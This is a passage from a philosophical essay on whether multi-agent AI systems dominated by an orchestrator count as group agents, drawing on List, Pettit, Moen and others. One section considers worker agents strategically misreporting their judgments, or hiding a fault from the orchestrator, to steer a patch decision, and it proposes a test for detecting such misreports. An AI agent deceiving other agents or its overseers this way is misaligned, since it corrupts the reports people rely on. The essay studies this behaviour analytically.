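In the column for highest total utility, the "dictator" is an ordinary citizen. A tax that affects everyone equally has the same effect under both rules, so it would not reveal the dictator, but changing one citizen's preferences at a time would. The same applies to a multi-agent AI system. If a tester gives every agent the same new goal and the group pursues it, a dictator and an equal vote would both produce that result.

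Even changing one agent's preferences at a time can mislead if the changes are too small. Under the median rule, the middle agent looks like a dictator until the tester makes a change large enough to put another agent in the middle. This is why the middle agent looked like a dictator in the vote on testing time.

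## Whether a dominated group is still an agent

Suppose a tester changes one agent's preferences at a time and finds that the group always follows the orchestrator and no one else. The system then contains at least one agent, the orchestrator, but philosophers disagree about whether the group is also an agent.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) requires an agent to have beliefs that represent how things are, desires or goals that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its environment to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. An orchestrator could meet all three conditions by itself, so a group that only carries out the orchestrator's decisions isn't obviously a second agent.

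### Judgments that don't follow from votes on the same question

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) is the best-known defence of the view that some groups are agents in their own right. List and Pettit accept that a group consists only of its members and the way they are organised. But they argue that a group can't always be consistent if it bases its judgment on each question only on the members' judgments on that question.

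In the patch example with two requirements, agent 1 accepts that the patch is both tested and reversible, agent 2 accepts only that it is tested, and agent 3 accepts only that it is reversible. A group that votes on each requirement separately therefore deploys the patch, although agents 2 and 3 think it shouldn't. If agent 3 stops accepting that the patch is reversible, the group holds it back, even though no agent has changed its mind about deployment. The group's judgment about deployment therefore depends on what its members think about other questions.

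Under a dictator this never happens, because the group's judgment on each question is the dictator's. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, states that a group governed by a dictator is not an agent on this view. He adds that a group strictly governed by a majority is not an agent either, since its attitudes are those of the majority.

All four example systems therefore fail List and Pettit's requirement. The heavy-vote, majority and vote-counter systems have no dictator, but each chooses between two options by counting votes on those options. A group can therefore lack a dominant member and still not be a group agent in this sense. Groups that reason from premises or revise their judgments to fit earlier commitments are better candidates.

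*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's central argument is invalid. List and Pettit note that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief in one proposition may depend on the members' attitudes to others. They infer that facts about the group can't readily be reduced to facts about its members, or predicted from them. In the patch example, however, anyone who knows the rule and the six votes on the premises can work out what the group will do. The group's judgment is then as predictable as a dictator's, though harder to trace.

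In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) argue that the conditions List and Pettit place on group judgments can't naturally be read as descriptions of how groups judge, or as standards that groups ought to meet. If so, violating one of these conditions is weak evidence that a group has a mind of its own, whether or not it has a dictator.

List also argues, independently of voting paradoxes, that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. Economists treat firms as agents, and international relations theorists do the same with states. We don't need to treat pedestrians on a street as a group agent, or even workers on strike, because their individual aims explain what they do. We don't seem to need to for a dictatorship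 either, since the dictator's beliefs and goals explain the group's decisions.

Preference substitution shows whose goals prevail, but an agent also needs beliefs, which makes one kind of dominated group harder to classify. Suppose an orchestrator sets the goal, while a program combines the workers' findings and picks the action that best serves it. If the orchestrator never sees the findings, no single member has both the goal and the beliefs that explain the group's actions. Explaining those actions would then require referring to the whole system, even though the orchestrator's wishes always prevail. If the orchestrator reads the findings and accepts them, it has both the goal and the beliefs, and the case for treating the group as a second agent is weak again.

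### What is at stake for AI systems

List suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. But he points out that a group's attitudes are made up of its members' attitudes, whereas human designers only help to cause an AI system's attitudes. A multi-agent AI system is both made up of AI agents and designed by people. The dictator confound concerns the system's relation to its member agents.

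The answer affects who can be held responsible for harm. List discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts did not hold anyone as responsible as the harm seemed to warrant. List thinks such gaps can be closed by holding the organisation itself responsible, which makes sense only if the organisation is an agent.

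If a dominated group is not an agent in addition to its members, only the members and the people behind the group can be held responsible. A human dictator who knowingly gives the orders would be an obvious candidate for responsibility. An orchestrator might not be, because List also requires that a responsible agent can make moral judgments and respond to them, has access to the relevant information, and controls the choice. The tests for dominance address only control. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible.

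### Hobbes's spokesman

List and Pettit contrast their view with that of Thomas Hobbes, who held in *Leviathan* (1651) that a crowd becomes one "person" when each member authorises a representative to speak and act for them. In his view, the crowd's unity comes from the representative, which may be one individual or an assembly that decides by majority.

List and Pettit call this redundant realism. The group agent exists, but anything we say about its will could be said about the representative's will instead. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) follows Pettit's later work in describing Hobbes's group as a pragmatic fiction, a way of speaking that gives decisions more weight and legitimacy. Moen thinks this description plainly fits a dictatorship. Pettit objects that it fits an assembly less well, because the assembly's majorities can contradict each other and so fail to give the group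 a single voice.

In Hobbes's terms, the orchestrator of the dictator system is the group's representative. In the vote-counter system, the five workers are the assembly and the orchestrator is only its clerk. An important difference from Hobbes's state is that the workers in a typical AI system haven't authorised anyone. The orchestrator may have all the power of Hobbes's representative, but its authority comes from outside the group, because a developer gave it its position.

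### How outsiders could know what a group wants

Impossibility results show that no rule except dictatorship can combine members' beliefs and intentions so that the group's always fit together. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts these results but draws the opposite conclusion from List and Pettit. In his reconstruction of their argument, they assume that group intentions are rational and conclude that some don't follow from the members' attitudes by any rule. Flanagan replies that nobody could identify such an intention.

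We can find out what a person intends by asking, without knowing anything about their neurons, because people have direct access to their own minds. A group's spokesman has no such access to the group's attitude and has to work it out as anyone else would, from the members' votes and the rule for combining them. Flanagan infers that any group intention we can identify must follow a rule, so we have to give up the assumption that group intentions are fully rational.

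He keeps a minimal standard, which includes transitivity. People readily attribute a decision to a court even when its majority opinions on the reasons contradict that decision, as in the US Supreme Court's *Tidewater* case of 1949. They are much more reluctant to attribute an intention to a group whose majority preferences form a cycle.

This argument concerns groups without a dictator. A dictatorship avoids the conflict because "do what the orchestrator decides" is a rule, and a consistent orchestrator makes the group consistent. On Flanagan's view, a dominated group can therefore have intentions. Those intentions reduce to the orchestrator's, but he thinks every group's identifiable intentions reduce to its members' attitudes in some way, so a dominated group lacks nothing that other groups have.

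Flanagan also distinguishes consistency from rationality in the fuller sense. If a chairman decides whenever the members' judgments conflict, the group's judgments will be consistent, but the group will not have resolved the conflict by reflecting on it. The group that uses agent 1's ranking to break cycles works the same way. It would pass any test for cycles and meet Flanagan's minimal standard, but that would not show that the group had reasoned about anything.

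Coherence tests raise a difficulty for Flanagan's claim about knowledge. A tester can put thousands of questions to a multi-agent system and fit a ranking to the answers without knowing how the members' preferences were combined. The tester must assume that a certain output counts as the group's answer, but that assumption is much weaker than knowledge of the aggregation rule. His argument therefore seems less convincing for these systems than for courts and committees, which leave far fewer decisions to study.

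### Members who vote strategically

Moen holds that groups are not agents, even when nobody dominates them. In *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), Moen argues that members can control a group's judgments by misreporting their own.

In the patch example, agents 2 and 3 both oppose deployment, but the group deploys if everyone votes honestly on the premises. If these two agents care mainly about stopping the deployment, agent 2 can falsely report that the patch is not tested, and agent 3 that it is not reversible. The patch then fails both votes. If the group voted directly on deployment instead, the two agents would vote honestly and get the same decision.

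Now suppose that agent 2 cares mainly that the group accepts "tested", and agent 3 cares mainly that it accepts "reversible". They will vote honestly on the premises. If the group gives priority to the vote on deployment, they will vote for deployment against their own judgment, so that the group doesn't have to reject a premise. The group therefore deploys the patch under both procedures.

| What agents 2 and 3 care about | Group votes on the premises | Group votes on deployment |
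|---|---|---|
| The decision | Hold back | Hold back |
| The premises | Deploy | Deploy |

The decision depends on what the members want, not on the procedure. Moen concludes that the procedure is only part of the environment in which individuals pursue their aims, not a group mind that forms its own judgments.

He supports this with a theorem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. Any rule that can produce three or more outcomes is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation, meaning that for some combination of members' preferences, one member can get a better result by misreporting its own. Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for connected judgments. This is a problem for List and Pettit because members may be able to control a group without a dictator by misreporting, while the attitudes of a group with a dictator reduce to the dictator's.

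But like Arrow's theorem, these results show only what can happen in some profile, not how often it happens. Moen's examples also need members who know roughly how the others will vote and are willing to mislead them. He grants that if members preferred to be honest, the procedure would determine the group's judgments, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it, but he sees no reliable way to make people prefer honesty.

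Unlike committees, developers can instruct an agent to report truthfully, or ask it whether a patch is reversible without telling it what depends on the answer. Neither step guarantees honesty, but a tester can check for strategic reports by giving a worker a reason to want the patch released, keeping its evidence the same, and seeing whether its report on reversibility changes. If the report changes, Moen's objection applies to that group.

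Moen (2023) adds that whoever chooses the questions also has power. In the patch example with honest voters, an orchestrator that asks only about deployment gets a no, and one that asks only about the two premises and deduces the answer on deployment gets a yes. The orchestrator doesn't need a vote to do this. It is not a dictator, because if all three agents said yes to everything, the result would be yes whichever questions it asked. A tester who changed the orchestrator's preferences after it had chosen the questions would find no influence.

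Strategic voting can give a group a belief that none of its members holds. In one of Moen's examples, every member of a political party believes that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but most vote against this statement because they don't want the party committed to cutting emissions. If we treat the party as one agent, its error is baffling, since the evidence was easy to find and all the members had accepted it.

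Moen's problem of false beliefs is more serious for groups that share power than for dominated groups. If a worker in a dominated group hides a fault from the orchestrator to get a patch released, the orchestrator has a false belief for the ordinary reason that the worker deceived it.

### Unity as an achievement

The philosopher Carol Rovane agrees with List and Pettit that groups can be agents, but she doubts that voting procedures can make them agents. People who vote the same way on one question often have different reasons, and those reasons will divide them on the next question. She would start by asking what rationality requires of a single agent, and then whether several people could meet those requirements together. They would have to deliberate from a shared point of view and resolve the conflicts among all the considerations they bring.

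Rovane thinks this kind of unity always takes effort, even within one person, so several people can form one agent and one person can contain several. When people form a group agent, part of each person's thinking belongs to the group, and the rest is a separate point of view smaller than a whole person's. Flanagan rejects such theories because he thinks outsiders could identify an intention only if it followed from the members' attitudes by a rule.

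On Rovane's account, finding a dominant orchestrator doesn't settle whether the group is an agent. If the orchestrator weighs the workers' findings and objections against each other, and the workers act on the result as their own conclusion, the deliberation may belong to the whole group even though one agent completes it. If the orchestrator instead overrules workers that keep pursuing their own aims, only the orchestrator is unified.

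Rovane's standard is just as demanding for groups without a dictator. John Rawls imagined citizens choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, so that each would reason in the same way and reach the same result. Rovane regards this as at best a borderline case of group agency, because each citizen could do all the reasoning alone. The same would apply to copies of one language model that agree because they reason alike. They might make perfectly coherent choices without a dominant member and still have hardly any group agency.

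### When prediction is enough

The behavioural view sets a lower standard. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a system as an agent if we can usefully predict a wide range of its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them. A chess computer qualifies because, although someone could in principle predict its moves from its circuits, it is far easier to predict them by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

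A dictatorship passes this test easily. If the orchestrator is rational and the group always does what the orchestrator decides, the orchestrator's beliefs and goals predict the group's behaviour as well as they predict the orchestrator's own. The pollution simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues implies that a model of a single agent can perfectly fit a group under a fixed dictator.

A defender of the behavioural view could accept that the dominated group is an agent. Even if true, this would tell us little, because the beliefs and goals attributed to the group also describe the orchestrator, and the group's agency would not be evidence that the other members' preferences influence what the group does.

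The alternative is to add a condition for group agency. Moen (2023) applies Dennett's principle that we should attribute no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need to make sense of its behaviour. If a dictator controls the group, the dictator's own intelligence and rationality are enough, so we should not attribute any more to the group itself. Moen thinks the members' beliefs and goals are also enough in every other group, so on his view the principle rules out group agents altogether.

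A weaker version would require that describing the group take less work than describing its members. Describing a dictatorship as a group saves no work, because the group's goals are identical to the dictator's. For fifty agents that vote on premises, a single group description could replace fifty sets of judgments and a voting rule. This version therefore excludes dictatorships but allows some other groups to be agents. Its drawback is that whether a group is an agent depends partly on what the observer already knows.

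Another possible condition is that the group's goals must survive a change in any one member's preferences. A dictatorship fails this condition, and a large group that votes by majority will usually pass. But a group with a fixed list of priorities always passes, because its members' preferences never affect its goals. It seems strange that a group can best meet a condition for group agency by ignoring all its members.

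List needs no extra condition because he treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. A tester who can predict a group's behaviour by treating it as a single agent has a reason to think that it is one. Finding a dictator weakens that reason because it offers another explanation for the successful predictions. List's view fits the dictator confound better than Dennett's does, since it allows a coherence test to provide evidence that later turns out to be misleading.

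### A leader bound by earlier commitments

Some groups have a leader that decides every new question but must respect what the group has already accepted. Suppose a group has accepted that a patch is tested, and that it will deploy the patch if and only if it is tested and reversible. A new orchestrator then takes charge. It thinks the patch is reversible but not tested, so it would rather not deploy the patch. But if it rules that the patch is reversible, the group must deploy it.

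The orchestrator alone answered the only open question, yet the group reached a decision that the orchestrator opposes. The group's judgments are unified because it keeps a record and must respect it. By List and Pettit's standard, this group has a better claim to be an agent than the majority system, even though its current orchestrator has far more power than any member of that system.

Whether a dominated group is still an agent depends partly on what keeps its decisions consistent with its record. If a program rejects any decision that contradicts the record, the constraint belongs to the organisation. If the orchestrator can edit the record but doesn't, the group is coherent only as long as the orchestrator keeps to it. A tester can distinguish these cases by giving the orchestrator a strong reason to break a commitment and seeing whether the group still keeps it. It also matters who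 made the commitments, because an orchestrator that keeps to its own past decisions shows only the consistency over time that a single agent can have.

Moen's objection applies here too. The orchestrator could stop the deployment by ruling that the patch is not reversible, even though it believes it is. The record would stay consistent. The group's commitments therefore limit such a leader only when it cannot get the outcome it wants by answering a question falsely.

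### Leaders that take turns

With rotating leadership, a single member makes each decision, but no member is a dictator over every decision. The three agents with the software fault in the earlier example rank the options *a, b, c*, *b, c, a* and *c, a, b*. If agent 1 chooses between *a* and *b*, agent 2 between *b* and *c*, and agent 3 between *c* and *a*, the group prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, which is the same cycle that majority voting produced.

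If the agents' rankings are random and independent, and a different agent answers each of the three questions, the answers are also independent, so the group is coherent only 75% of the time, the same as if it flipped coins. If one agent answers all three questions before another takes over, every set of answers is coherent, but the group's goals may change with each new leader. In the pollution simulation, a single-agent model couldn't predict the behaviour of countries whose dictator was drawn at random.

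If leaders with conflicting preferences take turns within a set of questions and the group still stays coherent, its coherence must come from something other than one leader's preferences. The group might, for example, require each leader to respect earlier decisions. After agent 1 has chosen *a* over *b* and agent 2 has chosen *b* over *c*, agent 3 must accept *a* over *c*, although it prefers *c* to *a*. The group ends up with *a, b, c*, which is agent 1's ranking, even though agent 1 made only one of the choices. If agent 2 had gone first and agent 3 second, the result would have been agent 2's ranking.

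The first two leaders contribute one preference each, and the requirement to respect earlier choices settles the third comparison, whatever the last leader prefers. A tester who compared rankings would suspect a dictator in both cases, but the unity comes from how the group is organised, although the order of the turns still gives some members an advantage.

### A new model in the same role

If a developer replaces the model behind the orchestrator and the group keeps pursuing the same goals, those goals might belong to the group itself, as a company that keeps its strategy under a new chief executive seems to have a strategy of its own. But the new model may share the old one's preferences, or both models may be following goals written in the orchestrator's instructions.

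To separate these possibilities, the tester can choose a second model that prefers something different when tested alone, and write a second set of instructions with a different goal. The table shows which goal the group would pursue if one source fully determined that goal.

| What the tester replaces | Goal comes from the model | Goal comes from the instructions | Goal comes from the rest of the system |
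|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Old | Old | Old |
| The orchestrator's model | New | Old | Old |
| The orchestrator's instructions | Old | New | Old |
| Both | New | New | Old |

In practice the sources may mix. In Bai and colleagues' simulated surgical department, an autocratic chair still favoured immediate operations after the researchers changed the model used for the chair and its deputy. This suggests that instructions can preserve much of a leader's character when the model changes.

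The unity lies in a member if the goal comes from the model, and in the organisation if it comes from the rest of the system, such as shared records that every orchestrator must follow. Goals that come from the instructions are harder to assign to either. The orchestrator may still be a dictator at any given moment, since its preference, shaped by the instructions, becomes the group's. By List and Pettit's standard, the group's attitudes still reduce to those of whichever model fills the role. The behavioural view gives a slightly stronger case for calling the group an agent, because predictions based on the group's goals still hold after the model is replaced, while predictions based on the old model's own preferences do not.

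Instructions written by a developer don't by themselves count against the group's being an agent. List compares designers to parents, who help shape their children but don't act through them once the children are adults. The comparison fails if the developer keeps rewriting the goals and the system follows every change. The developer would then have a dictator's power over the group without being one of its members, and tests that changed only the agents' preferences could miss that power.
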